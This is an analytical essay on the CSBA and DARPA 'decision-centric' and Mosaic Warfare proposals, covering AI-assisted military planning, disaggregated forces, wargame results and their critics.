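# Decision-Centric Warfare: The CSBA Proposal for AI-Enabled Military Command

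## The argument for winning by decision instead of attrition

Decision-centric warfare is a proposal for how the United States military should use artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems. Under the proposal, US forces would win by making faster and better decisions than the enemy and by confronting it with more problems than it can solve. This differs from attrition, which means destroying enough of the enemy's forces that it can no longer fight.

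*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) is the main statement of the idea. Bryan Clark, a former submariner, had advised the head of the US Navy. Dan Patt came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Harrison Schramm is a helicopter pilot turned operations researcher. All three were then fellows of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. DARPA sponsored the study.

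### Where the idea came from

DARPA had a stake in the answer because its Strategic Technology Office had presented Mosaic Warfare in August 2017, a concept for a force of many small, cheap units that commanders can combine and recombine like tiles. DARPA reasoned in *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) that satellites, stealth aircraft and precision munitions bring less advantage once comparable technology is on sale around the world, and that a weapon that takes decades to develop can be obsolete on delivery. Patt was the office's deputy director, and *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) credits him and the director, Tom Burns, with coining the term. So one of the three people who assessed the concept for CSBA had helped to invent it, which matters most for the wargames that CSBA ran to test it.

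An earlier version appeared in April 2019 under the name "Decision Maneuver". In it, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2019) treated Mosaic Warfare as one way to carry out a broader approach, and the 2020 report likewise uses it as the worked example of decision-centric warfare. Clark and Patt then moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, and wrote two more reports with Tim Walton in 2021. Clark presented *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare* as a remedy for a military that over-prepares for high-intensity war. A Hudson Institute newsletter introduced *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare* by comparing its command software to Uber and Google Maps.

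The phrase "decision-centric warfare" predates the CSBA proposal. In February 2006 Eric DeLange, an Air Force major at the Naval War College, proposed it as a better name for network-centric warfare, the Pentagon's leading idea at the time about fighting with linked computers and sensors. DeLange (2006), in *Decision-Centric Warfare*, complained that the word "network" drew attention to the technology when the point was to help commanders decide. A Google search for the new phrase already returned results, all of which mentioned network-centric warfare. Clark and his co-authors use the phrase for an alternative to network-centric warfare, which they reject.

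### Maneuver and the enemy's orientation

The proposal builds on maneuver warfare, which seeks to win by disrupting the enemy's cohesion and plans and treats destruction as one of several ways to do so. Clark and colleagues take two methods from it. Dislocation keeps the enemy from reaching its objective when it planned to. Disruption attacks what is essential to the enemy's campaign, such as its supplies or its command and control (C2). C2 is the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces.

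Both methods work by imposing dilemmas, situations in which countering one threat leaves the enemy more exposed to another. For example, an army does best to mass in a defended position against a ground attack but to scatter and hide from an air attack. If both attacks come at once, either response leaves it more exposed to one of them. CSBA proposes creating far more of these dilemmas than ground and air forces manage together today, and imposing them too quickly for the enemy to regroup. It measures success by the number of distinct dilemmas and how quickly they are imposed.

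The CSBA proposal models an enemy commander's thinking on the OODA loop, military theorist John Boyd's description of decision in conflict as four steps: observe, orient, decide, and act. Observing means gathering information on both sides' forces. Orienting means working out what the other side is doing and why. Deciding means developing and choosing a course of action, which is a plan for which units do which tasks and how. Acting means carrying it out. Boyd advised attacking the enemy's orientation to slow the loop and eventually collapse it.

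Clark and colleagues add their own argument, that satellites, aircraft and other sensors, many of them commercial, have become too common for anyone to stop an enemy from seeing US forces. But US forces can still leave the enemy unsure which targets matter, what the US commander wants and how the attack will come. The proposal would leave an aircraft in view among many others and hide its purpose, whereas stealth hides the aircraft itself.

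### The break with network-centric warfare

Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka introduced network-centric warfare in 1998. Its supporters held that linking sensors, decision makers and weapons would improve information sharing, which would give everyone the same picture of the battle and so make command faster and missions more effective. Clark and colleagues object that this assumes a theater commander can see a whole region and talk to every unit in it. They don't expect a commander to be able to do either against an enemy with good jammers. They would let command relationships depend on which communications are working.

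Network-centric warfare is less centralized than this contrast implies. The definition that DeLange quotes from its founding literature includes "self-synchronization", meaning that units coordinate among themselves, and its proponents wrote of empowering every decision maker in the battle. It still differs from decision-centric warfare in that it depends on the network continuing to work. Its definition and tenets also concern the decisions of one's own side, whereas Clark and colleagues want to disrupt the enemy's decisions as well.

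Clark and Patt thought Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's programme for connecting forces across all the services, was repeating a mistake of the 2000s. In January 2021 they warned in Breaking Defense, a news site, that *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*. They welcomed a statement the week before by Lieutenant General Dennis Crall of the Joint Staff, who had called JADC2 an approach to decision-making. But most discussion of the programme still concerned connecting every sensor with every shooter across a theater. They argued that those links would fail in a contested electromagnetic spectrum, and that only part of the military's equipment is useful in any given situation anyway.

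Clark and Patt's deeper objection was to "forecast-centric" planning, in which a planner predicts the coming fight, picks the most efficient force for it and releases everything else for other work. This saves resources if the prediction is right but leaves the commander few alternatives if it is wrong. They thought it likely to be wrong about China, whose forces were gaining territory and influence without starting the large war that long-range missiles are meant for.

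The CSBA proposal favors optionality over forecasting. Optionality is the number and variety of courses of action open to a commander, now and later. Clark explained the idea in March 2021 at the Hudson Institute's event *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare and the Future of Joint Command and Control* (2021), where Crall also spoke. According to the remarks that appear in Acquisition Talk's *Optionality*, a commander wants more options than the opponent has. Having more options makes it more likely that one of them is good, and it gives the opponent more to prepare for. A force gains options by splitting into units that can be combined in many ways. It reduces the enemy's options by confusing enemy sensors or degrading enemy communications. Software for commanders should therefore estimate how each plan would affect the choices available afterwards. Acquisition Talk points out that this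 reasoning holds only under uncertainty, because with perfect knowledge there would be one best plan and every other option would be wrong.

Having more options does not by itself speed up a decision. DeLange had warned of "analysis paralysis", in which commanders keep collecting information after it stops improving the decision, and having too many plans could have the same effect. Clark accepts that this can happen to human staffs. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a December 2021 chapter, Clark expects staffs with too many possible plans to fall back on doctrine and habit, which an enemy can predict. The claim that more options bring speed therefore holds only if software can sort them.

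When the Pentagon released an eight-page public summary of its JADC2 strategy, Clark and Patt argued in *The Pentagon Should Focus JADC2 on Warfighters, Not Service Equities* that the top-down approach was not working. Others want more integration. *Modern War Demands a Data-Centric, Cloud-Based Command and Control Architecture* (Real Clear Defense, 2026) criticizes US systems as siloed and archaic and takes Ukraine's command architecture as the model.

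### Five premises

The case for the proposal rests on five premises:

1. Stealth, precision weapons and long-range networks have spread to China and Russia, so they no longer give US forces a lasting lead.
2. The United States cannot afford to restore that lead by buying more and better versions of today's ships, aircraft and formations.
3. The next military competition will be over information and decisions.
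4. A force with more options than its enemy can defeat the enemy's aims without destroying its forces.
5. AI and autonomous systems now make such a force possible.

The claims about the spread of weapons and the problem of cost are well supported. Clark and colleagues note that the F-22 fighter took about 30 years to develop, and that the Soviet and then the Russian military fielded six generations of air defences in that time. The US military shrank over two decades while its budget grew, partly because each ship, aircraft and unit cost more to buy, maintain and crew. Pentagon leaders nonetheless said they needed a force up to 15 percent larger. The 2020 budget put more than $100 billion into large crewed ships and aircraft, about twenty times what it gave to smaller uncrewed systems. This evidence supports buying cheap weapons in large numbers, but it doesn't favour decision over attrition,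 because a general could use the same weapons for either.

The premise about AI was largely a forecast in 2020. CSBA complained that the Pentagon was using AI only to speed up existing work, as in Project Maven, which had software interpret surveillance images. Ukraine has since fielded something much closer to CSBA's idea. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* (2026) describes a program called GIS Arta that pools target reports from drones, radars and smartphones and matches each one to the gun, mortar, missile or drone best placed to hit it.

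The remaining claims are that the contest is now about decisions and that options can substitute for destroying enemy forces. Without them, the proposal would only be a plan to buy cheaper equipment.

### Is attrition receding?

As evidence of a new kind of contest, the CSBA proposal cites Chinese, Russian and American doctrinal writing, all of which treats information as central to future war. It also cites gray-zone operations, in which China and Russia use paramilitaries, propaganda and threats to gain ground without open war. It places both in a history of competitions that moved from industrial output in the Second World War to nuclear weapons, then stealth and precision, and now decisions. The Hudson Institute's summary of the second 2021 report concludes that "attrition is receding as a mechanism to achieve national security objectives."

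The gray-zone evidence also supports keeping the ability to win by attrition. The 2020 report acknowledges that rivals may choose such tactics partly because US and allied forces would beat them in a war of attrition. If so, attrition is no less important than before, because US strength in it deters rivals from fighting that way. They might return to it if the United States let that strength lapse.

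Russia's opening plan for its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine had more in common with maneuver than with attrition. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* recounts that Russian forces tried to seize an airport outside Kyiv and sent armored columns deep into the country to take key points, disrupt Ukrainian command and cause a quick collapse. Ukraine did not collapse, and from late 2022 the war settled into trenches, minefields and artillery duels. Drones made artillery more accurate but did not ease the deadlock, and both casualties and tempo came to depend on the supply of shells. According to *Russian Views On The Future Of Manoeuvrist Approach*, Russian military thinkers concede that they had been selective about the lessons of earlier decades.

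Ukraine is an awkward case for the proposal because it fought in much the way the proposal recommends, yet the war stayed attritional. Ukrainian units used large numbers of cheap drones, gave junior leaders authority to strike, and used software that could reassign a task if a unit was lost or jammed. They cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours or days to minutes, sometimes seconds.

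Two Ukrainian campaigns were exceptions to the war's pattern of attrition. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through thinly held lines near Kharkiv and retook large areas within days. At sea, Ukraine had almost no navy but used explosive drone boats to drive Russia's main warships out of Sevastopol. The Black Sea campaign is the best real example of defeating an enemy's aims without defeating its whole force, though Ukraine still did it by destroying ships. The conflict is only a partial test of decision-centric warfare, because Ukraine's systems do not all work together, its commanders delegate unevenly, and Russia adapts too. The war refutes the idea that attrition was on its way out, but it is still unknown whether a force that could recombine freely would have escaped the deadlock.

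Heather Venable argues in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict* (2020) that nobody has shown that paralysing an enemy works against an opponent of equal strength. She traces the idea from J.F.C. Fuller, a British theorist of tank warfare, through Boyd to the current American doctrine of "multiple dilemmas", and finds heavy attrition behind most of the campaigns that its advocates admire. Fuller drew the idea partly from the German breakthroughs of spring 1918, which cost Germany 239,000 casualties, only 9,000 fewer than the British and French suffered, and brought no strategic success. In Italy in 1944, airmen credited the fall of Rome to their paralysis of the German army, but the Allies also had massive reinforcements, better weather and infantry that had learned to follow the artillery closely. Venable is criticising Pentagon doctrine, not the CSBA report, but her objection applies to both because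 they rely on the same mechanism. She does not prefer attrition on principle, but expects it to dominate wars between great powers because so much is at stake in them.

Amos Fox, another critic, has since written a book that, by Schweitzer Online's description, uses Ukraine, Syria and the Israel-Hamas war to argue that wars of attrition will remain the norm this century. *The Relevance Of Positional Warfare In The Manoeuvrist Approach* reports Stephen Biddle's more conditional view that war tends towards attrition when neither side uses its forces much better than the other. Clark and Patt could accept that, since their proposal is a plan for using forces much better than the opponent does. Defenders of maneuver also concede a good deal. An article that the U.S. Naval Institute published in November 2023 grants that technology now favours the defender, but notes that the same was true at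 Gettysburg and on the Western Front, and that armies later recovered the ability to move. The Institute of New Europe dates the collapse of classic mechanised operations to 2022–2023 but sees maneuver continuing at lower levels of command.

Clark and his co-authors never proposed to give up destruction. In the JADC2 article, Clark and Patt wrote that maneuver warfare "still employs attrition", and in December 2021 Clark described attrition as one way of creating dilemmas, though he relied mainly on delay, denial and disruption. Keeping a role for attrition makes the proposal more sensible but harder to test, because almost any campaign combines attrition with these other methods. Clark also made a larger concession, that leaders are more likely to turn to attrition when their government's survival is at stake, and that the lethality and toughness of individual units may then matter as much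 as decisions do. This fits the war in Ukraine, but it is a problem for the proposal, because the cases that motivate it include a full invasion of Taiwan or of a Baltic state, which would put a government's survival at stake from the first day.

### An enemy that orients by machine

The attack on orientation assumes that complexity confuses the enemy. Clark and colleagues reason that an enemy facing many small, shifting units must either attack nearly all of them or lose time working out which ones matter, and that either choice hurts it. Cheap drones have made it easier to attack nearly all of them. A defender that can see whatever moves and has a cheap weapon for each target has less need to know what the attacker intends.

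AI may do the same for the second choice. Venable warned in 2020 that the American assumption of deciding faster could fail if competitors integrate AI into their decisions more successfully. Patt's mathematical case for the mosaic force, as he put it to Magnuson, is that connecting every sensor to every decision maker and every weapon creates thousands upon thousands of combinations. But a US commander needs software to pick good combinations, and an enemy with similar software could search for the same ones. The enemy would only have to rank the likely combinations, not consider them all. The US would keep some advantages because it knows its own intentions and can stage feints, but China and Russia can deceive too. By Clark's own account, their concepts already call for feeding an opponent false data to spoil its orientation, and a commander who relies on software to interpret the battle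 is vulnerable to this.

Clark and Patt have since moved some way towards their critics on this point. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark, Crone and Patt (2026) list AI and ubiquitous sensing among the tools now available worldwide. They expect a lasting edge to come from "adaptation in contact", which means using what each engagement reveals to change software, electronic signatures and tactics across a whole force before the next one. They state that this does not rely on faster decisions within an engagement, because an enemy countermeasure can immediately undo a brilliant tactical decision. The change is one of emphasis, since Clark had already written in 2021 that militaries must also compete by evolving their equipment over time, and the 2026 report still calls for AI tools that reveal options. However, it treats speed of decision in battle, which was central to the 2020 report, as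 secondary.

In an interview summarised by JED (2026), an electronic warfare journal, Clark gave two examples. Ukraine has held off a far larger army by adapting faster, and both sides are now in what he called an "adaptation competition". After thousands of US strikes, Iran could still threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz with low-cost uncrewed systems. The Iranian case supports the claim that destroying an enemy's forces may not defeat its aims, and it shows a weaker opponent using cheap, scattered units to keep its options open against the United States.

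## How the force and its command system would work

### Splitting up the destroyer

A destroyer carries its own sensors, command center and weapons, so the ships in a group of three largely duplicate each other's functions. Clark and colleagues would replace that group with a frigate and several uncrewed surface vessels that each do only one or two jobs. This approach, called disaggregation, splits the functions of one large platform among several smaller and cheaper units. In the air, one fighter directing a group of drones and long-range missiles could replace a pair of fighters. In 2019, Clark and colleagues suggested that a 20-person platoon could split into four-person teams with small ground and air robots for sensing, protection and supply.

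The main argument for using smaller, uncrewed units is that a commander can risk losing them. A destroyer costs too much to risk on a feint, but a commander can send a cheap uncrewed boat on a probe even if the enemy will probably sink it. A commander can also send just enough force for one task and use the rest elsewhere. A varied force is also harder to counter. An enemy may have bought ballistic missiles to keep aircraft carriers out of range, but they are little use against drones and against missiles launched from submarines and uncrewed vessels. And engineers can fit a new radar to a simple boat sooner than to a destroyer, where it has to work with everything else on board.

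Most of today's fleet would stay. CSBA projected US procurement spending at about $2.3 trillion from 2019 to 2035, and the mosaic force it designed for its wargames used about $100 billion of that.

### From kill chain to kill web

A kill chain is the sequence of sensing, deciding and striking. In its oldest form, a single ship or aircraft does all three. Jamming its radio doesn't stop it, but it can hit only targets it finds itself. Militaries then linked platforms so that one could guide another's missile, which extended their reach. But engineers fix those links in advance, which is why Clark and colleagues regard China's forces as relatively inflexible.

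A kill web is a set of units that can form many kill chains, and planners choose among those chains before a mission. Mosaic Warfare would also let the units recombine during the mission. A drone that set out as a sensor could become a decoy, or relay messages after the enemy shoots down the relay drone.

Clark and colleagues measure this flexibility with a complexity score. They count the combinations of sensor, command node and weapon that a force package (the units assigned to a task) could form, then take the natural logarithm of that count. The invented example below gives each destroyer one sensor, one command node and one weapon.

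| Force package | Possible kill chains | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|
| Three destroyers that cannot share data | 3 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Three destroyers that can share data | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | ln 27 = 3.30 |
| A frigate and uncrewed vessels with 6 sensors, 2 command nodes and 5 weapons, all sharing data | 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 | ln 60 = 4.09 |

The mixed package scores about 3.0 more than the unconnected destroyers, but 2.2 of that comes from data sharing, which the Navy could also give to destroyers. Splitting up the ships adds only 0.8, though it makes some losses less damaging. Sinking a sensor boat leaves the mixed package with 50 of its 60 kill chains, while sinking one of the connected destroyers leaves 8 of their 27. Sinking the frigate would leave only 20 of the 60 if it carries one of each component. The mixed package also depends more on its links. If the enemy jams every radio, each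 destroyer can still fight alone, but the frigate may be the only vessel in the mixed package that can, which would leave the package with one kill chain and a score of zero.

Clark and colleagues expect the enemy to struggle to read a force with a high score, but the formula includes nothing about the enemy. All 60 chains in the example end in one of five weapons, so a defender that shoots at whatever comes near has only five launchers to deal with.

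### What small units cannot do

Sharing data is hard because US forces use many communication standards and have few systems to translate between them. DARPA's remedy is STITCHES, software that automatically writes the translation between two systems without requiring an upgrade to either. The Air Force used it in a live demonstration in 2020. In DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), a program manager explains that new equipment has to work with systems more than 40 years old.

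Small vessels also have limited endurance because they carry less fuel and have nobody aboard to repair them, so Clark and colleagues would use many of them and accept losing some. Supplying a scattered force that keeps regrouping is harder still. Their suggestions include pre-placed supplies, foraging and 3D printing, but they concede that the problem needs more research. Clark added in 2021 that small units will often need other forces to carry them into the theater and protect them. That brings back some of the original weakness, since an enemy that sinks the transport also sinks the drones aboard.

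Large crewed platforms remain better for some missions. Counterinsurgency, training and disaster relief need people on site, and a long patrol near a threatened ally needs endurance. Allies and rivals also know how to interpret the presence of a carrier group. Clark and colleagues warn that a rival might mistake a shifting mass of small units for weakness or preparation to attack, and strike first, while an ally might see it as a lack of resolve. They would therefore keep both large crewed platforms and small units in forward areas.

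### Human command and machine control

Human staffs could not plan for such a force quickly enough. Clark and colleagues would therefore leave command to people and give control to a "machine-enabled control system", software that matches units to a commander's tasks and proposes courses of action (COAs). The process has seven steps:

1. The commander enters the tasks, with the priority, timing, location and acceptable risk of each, and an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
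2. The control system finds the units within communication and keeps their number to what one person can manage.
3. The commander chooses which of those units to release.
4. The system invites bids for each task in order of priority. A unit's bid gives its position, its relevant capabilities and its condition.
5. The system combines units into force packages, simulates how they would do and proposes one or more COAs, each covering every task.
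6. The commander picks a COA, or revises the tasks and runs the system again.
7. Orders go out. Units report when they finish, or when they meet something that the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy force.

Each rerun takes time, and the enemy may destroy a unit while the commander is still deciding. Clark and colleagues accept this delay because they expect ordinary staff planning to take much longer.

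The bidding resembles a ride-hailing service, which gives a trip to a nearby driver with a suitable car. DARPA's *ACK* describes a program, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, that adapts e-commerce software for this bidding. Units offer effects in a "Capability Marketplace" without revealing how they would produce them, which protects secret capabilities. Drivers can compare fares in dollars, but the services have no common currency for deciding whether a submarine should take on an Air Force task when that might mean neglecting a Navy one. DARPA lists this lack of a common currency as one of the program's three main challenges.

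ACK also took part in the 2020 demonstration, where an air commander faced incoming cruise missiles. The software analyzed thousands of options and recommended the units to use and a "play" for directing them. After the commander chose, ACK passed the play to a fire-control system, which scrambled fighters and intercepted the missiles.

Clark and colleagues expected the control system to assess every combination and so find plans that no human staff would consider. Walton, in *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, likewise calls for a command scheme that covers the "entire option space". But Clark and Patt, in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, concede that there would probably not be enough time to build every plan from scratch. They would have AI adapt "playbooks" of earlier real or simulated operations. This is more practical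 but gives up some surprise, because an enemy can study past operations too.

### When jamming splits the force

The control system also changes who commands whom depending on which communications are working. Clark and colleagues call this Context-Centric C3 (command, control and communications).

Suppose a captain on a frigate commands 40 drones and boats along a coast, and jamming cuts off the northern end. A lieutenant on a patrol boat there can still reach 12 of the drones and boats. The control system runs on every unit, so it can make those 12 a separate cell under the lieutenant. Units relay messages to one another, so the lieutenant needs a direct link to only one of them. The system keeps related tasks within one cell, because two commanders who cannot talk may act in conflicting ways. Until contact returns, each cell uses its own sensors and AI models to estimate what the other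 is doing.

Under the existing US doctrine of mission command, subordinates such as the lieutenant act on their own initiative to carry out a senior commander's intent. Clark and colleagues think this would fail here because the lieutenant has no planning staff. Twelve different units can combine in more ways than one person can work through during a fight, so the lieutenant would decide badly or fall back on habit, as an overloaded staff would. The control system would do the planning that a staff normally does.

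Clark and Patt want that support to make mission command the normal way of commanding instead of the fallback. A distant headquarters has to commit several steps ahead in case it loses contact, whereas an officer on the spot can wait for better information. They also expect that many junior officers would make more varied choices than one headquarters would. But variety makes coordination harder, because the captain's software has to predict what the lieutenant is doing, and its predictions will be worst when the lieutenant picks an unusual plan.

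### What the AI predicts and who chooses the plans

Clark and colleagues give AI a narrow main job, predicting whether a COA will succeed. A detailed physical simulation may take minutes when the commander has seconds, but a machine-learning model trained on data from earlier operations can make the prediction faster. Deep neural networks need a lot of closely matching data, and there may be little for a task like jamming an enemy's air-defense radar, perhaps only data from simulated radars. For such cases, Clark and colleagues suggest methods that need less data, such as Bayesian inference. A model that learns from past operations will still be least reliable on plans that nobody has tried, which are the plans Clark and colleagues value most.

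People would still choose the goals. Clark and colleagues say that a system that set its own tasks and approved its own plans would be general AI, which they do not propose. They also want the control system to explain each course of action, for instance with a diagram of its movements, kill chains and communication needs, because machine-learning predictions are hard to trace back to the data behind them.

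The phrase "human command and machine control" overstates how cleanly the two are divided. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), three staff members of US European Command, define command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as the tools and processes for directing and monitoring action afterwards. By that definition, CSBA's control system performs part of command, because it draws up the plans before the commander decides.

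In CSBA's wargames, the software offered three courses of action (COAs) at a time, and players could not write their own. Clark and colleagues saw this rule as a guard against habit. Players who disliked all three COAs could only change the inputs, such as the tasks and their priorities, the estimate of the enemy, or the preference for crewed units, and run the software again. Each COA came with a "figure of merit", a single number that combined its effectiveness against the enemy with its fit to the commander's criteria. Players focused on this number when choosing, although Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a true measure of the force's capability.

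The commander therefore decides what to attempt and can refuse a plan, but the people who write the ranking formula largely decide which plans the commander sees. If their formula gives too little weight to the risk of escalation, for example, all three COAs may be too risky in that respect. Running the system again won't help unless the commander notices the problem and has an input that can correct it.

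The ranking matters more as software produces more plans. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies built planning tools and tested them against human staffs. The Pentagon said that two companies' tools in the second experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read.

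Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as leaving out the right sensor for the weather, which made them harder for a human to catch. The Department of War rated the software as accurate as humans, and mentions a case in which one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. If 70 percent of plans are valid and errors are independent, a commander who sees three plans will see at least one bad one about two times in three.

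The third experiment went better. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tools were viable. Humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers added its effects by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence about the kind of error Claude described. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a starting point. Letting officers rework a plan leaves more of the decision with them than CSBA's rule did, but it also lets them return to the habits the rule was meant to break.

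## What the wargames and models found

CSBA tested Mosaic Warfare in three wargames set around 2035. In the first, a US task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow backed by a great power. In the second, a regional power attacked US allies, and US forces had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and find nuclear material. In the third, US forces faced a network of radars, air defenses, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, with ships and submarines offshore, during a wider war across the Indian Ocean. Clark and colleagues chose contained conflicts unlikely to escalate into large-scale war, so no game resembled the invasion of Taiwan or of a Baltic state.

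Each game compared two US teams. The Traditional team had the force the Pentagon already intended to buy, and it planned operations much as a staff does today. The Mosaic team had some traditional ships and aircraft alongside its small units. CSBA made the two forces about equal in overall capability. The Mosaic team's command cell set the strategy, and its three planning cells each ran a third of the small units through a simplified version of the control system. Each turn covered two to six hours of fighting. Umpires worked out the results with a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same moves.

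CSBA set out to test five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Commanders can come to trust the control system's plans | Players quickly accepted most of them |
| Mosaic forces are more complex, which degrades enemy decisions | In the third game, the lower quartile of the Mosaic complexity scores lay above the Traditional team's upper quartile; nobody measured enemy decisions |
| Commanders can mount more actions at once | The Mosaic team mounted more, but the gap narrowed in the third game |
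| Commanders decide faster | Mosaic planning times were shorter and more consistent |
| Commanders can carry out their strategy better | In the third game, only the Mosaic team met its objective |

In the third game, both teams planned rapid attacks across the whole region at once. The Traditional team soon lost too many of its few, expensive units to keep this up, and switched to attacking targets one after another. In the last of three phases, it was still trying to wear down the missile launchers. The Mosaic team also opened with many small attacks and accepted heavy losses. It then massed against the main missile sites, and spread out again to stop the enemy from rebuilding. It met its objectives after two phases. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's.

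The difference in cost is good evidence for using cheap uncrewed units, although CSBA had to assume prices for equipment that did not exist. It is weaker evidence that a force can win without attrition, because the task was to degrade a missile complex and the Mosaic team spent the final phase hunting the remaining sensors and launchers with ground troops. Both teams also hoped to push enemy leaders into looking for a way out of the war, but the game could not test this because nobody played those leaders.

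### A scripted enemy and a lopsided comparison

CSBA wrote the enemy's moves in advance. The umpires sometimes switched to an alternative script after a Mosaic action, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the force's complexity was not necessarily the reason. The games therefore give no evidence for the central claim of decision-centric warfare, that a complex force confuses an enemy commander. The complexity scores don't support it either, because they count only a force's own possible kill chains, and a force split into many units was almost certain to score higher. Clark and colleagues recommended further games with live opponents, including some with their own Mosaic forces.

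The comparison also changed two things at once, because the Mosaic team had a new force and planning software while the Traditional team had neither. To separate the two effects, CSBA would have needed a Traditional team with software and a Mosaic team without it. Players described the software's plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them, while the Traditional team had to plan from scratch. Clark and colleagues concede that a simulation tool might have sped up the Traditional team too. They expected that team to remain slower because its planners would still have to assemble force packages by hand, but better software could do that for a traditional force.

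The Mosaic team also had more people, because CSBA wanted more participants to try the new process. Its size may explain some of its extra actions, though a larger team takes longer to agree.

In the third game, the Traditional team narrowed the gap by changing its habits, without any new equipment. Returning players let crewed units work out their own tactics, as mission command prescribes, and so had time to plan more actions. As losses mounted, the team went back to planning tactics in detail. It spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time left for a sixth. The format exaggerated the effect of this delay, since players who planned slowly lost a whole block of simulated fighting.

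CSBA also assumed away the main technical obstacles. Supply was easy because the scenarios lasted less than a month and extended no more than 300 nautical miles. The games included jamming, but every Mosaic unit could exchange data with the others, and at least one could reach the commander periodically. Unlike a real control system, the one in the games could not simulate a battle, and it used a very simple description of each unit. A Mosaic force is most likely to fail in practice because of these problems, so the results apply only if engineers solve all of them.

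The finding about trust is hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues report that players tended to accept the proposed plans "without significant question or analysis", and attribute this partly to the simplicity of the software. But they also report that players often questioned plans with unfamiliar mixes of units and wanted to know what each unit contributed. Players could not write their own plans, so accepting one of the three offered was the quickest way to keep playing.

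### Games against live opponents

*Small and Scalable are Beautiful* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019) describes two series of games at Marine Corps University in which people played the enemy. Benjamin Jensen taught at the university, and John Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA, so both had a stake in the concept.

The first series had 12 games, each with different players. A US battalion had to delay a motorized brigade that outnumbered it five to one until help arrived. In six games the battalion was a conventional Marine force with a few aircraft. In the other six it had comparable combat power, but half its systems were uncrewed, including small swarms of drones and munitions that circle before they strike. Players surrounded the enemy with the drones and attacked in pulses. Each time, the enemy lost key systems and broke into smaller groups that the battalion could defeat separately.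 This is some evidence that a Mosaic force can break an enemy's cohesion, though it did so by destroying equipment. Jensen and Paschkewitz do not report how the six conventional games ended, so it is unclear how much the uncrewed systems added.

The second series was a tournament of 30 one-hour games. Teams of two to five officers fought over a city, with a light infantry company on one side and a motorized company with irregular fighters on the other. They had drones, jammers, decoys and an automated planning tool that DARPA was developing. These systems often overwhelmed the teams. Most players had never had to think about signal strength or how visible their own radio emissions were, and even a simplified display of the spectrum was too much for many. Teams that couldn't use the new equipment fell back on conventional tactics and took heavy losses in fights for buildings.

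The winning teams moved fast, but usually along only two routes. They also tended to include someone who already knew electronic warfare or communications. One effective tactic was to jam the enemy's artillery, which freed the team's own guns to support its infantry. The most successful deception imitated a headquarters' radio traffic to hide the real headquarters. But several teams found that their decoys and feints failed because the enemy didn't understand the spectrum well enough to notice them, or didn't accurately report what it saw.

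That is a problem for the theory of imposing complexity, because an enemy has to notice a false pattern to be misled by it, and a poorly trained opponent may miss it. The success of attacks along two routes also suggests that adding dilemmas burdens the team creating them, which has to manage them too. CSBA's players did not face that burden in full, because software planned everything for them and their enemy could not exploit their mistakes.

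### Dividing forces in Colonel Blotto

In 2019 DARPA asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the Pentagon, to examine the basic advantages of Mosaic Warfare through modeling. One of RAND's models is a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

This illustrative example does not come from RAND. Red and Blue each have 6 points to divide among three battlefields, and whoever wins two wins the game. Red has two blocks worth 3 points each, so it can play only 3, 3, 0 or 6, 0, 0, in any order. Blue has six units worth 1 point each and plays 4, 1, 1 in random order.

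- **Red plays 3, 3, 0.** Two times in three, Blue's 4 meets one of Red's blocks and beats it. Blue also wins the battlefield that Red left empty, which gives it a majority. One time in three, the 4 lands on the empty battlefield and Blue wins only there.
- **Red plays 6, 0, 0.** Blue always wins two battlefields, because it has at least one unit everywhere and Red has left two empty.

Blue has no more strength than Red, but it can divide that strength more finely. If Red also had six single units, neither side would have an advantage. Blue's advantage also depends on secrecy. If Red knew which battlefield held four of Blue's units, it could send its blocks to the other two and win both.

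Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021), in *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, found that this advantage fades as the forces grow. The example suggests why, since with 60 points Red would have 20 blocks and could match almost any division of Blue's force to within a point or two.

Small units keep their advantage at any force size when several capabilities matter and their value varies by battlefield. Suppose one battlefield needs radar and another needs missiles. A destroyer carries both in a fixed proportion, so a commander who wants only its radar must send its missiles as well. Buying more destroyers does not change the proportion. This supports CSBA's proposal to separate functions and is a better argument for small units than their numbers alone.

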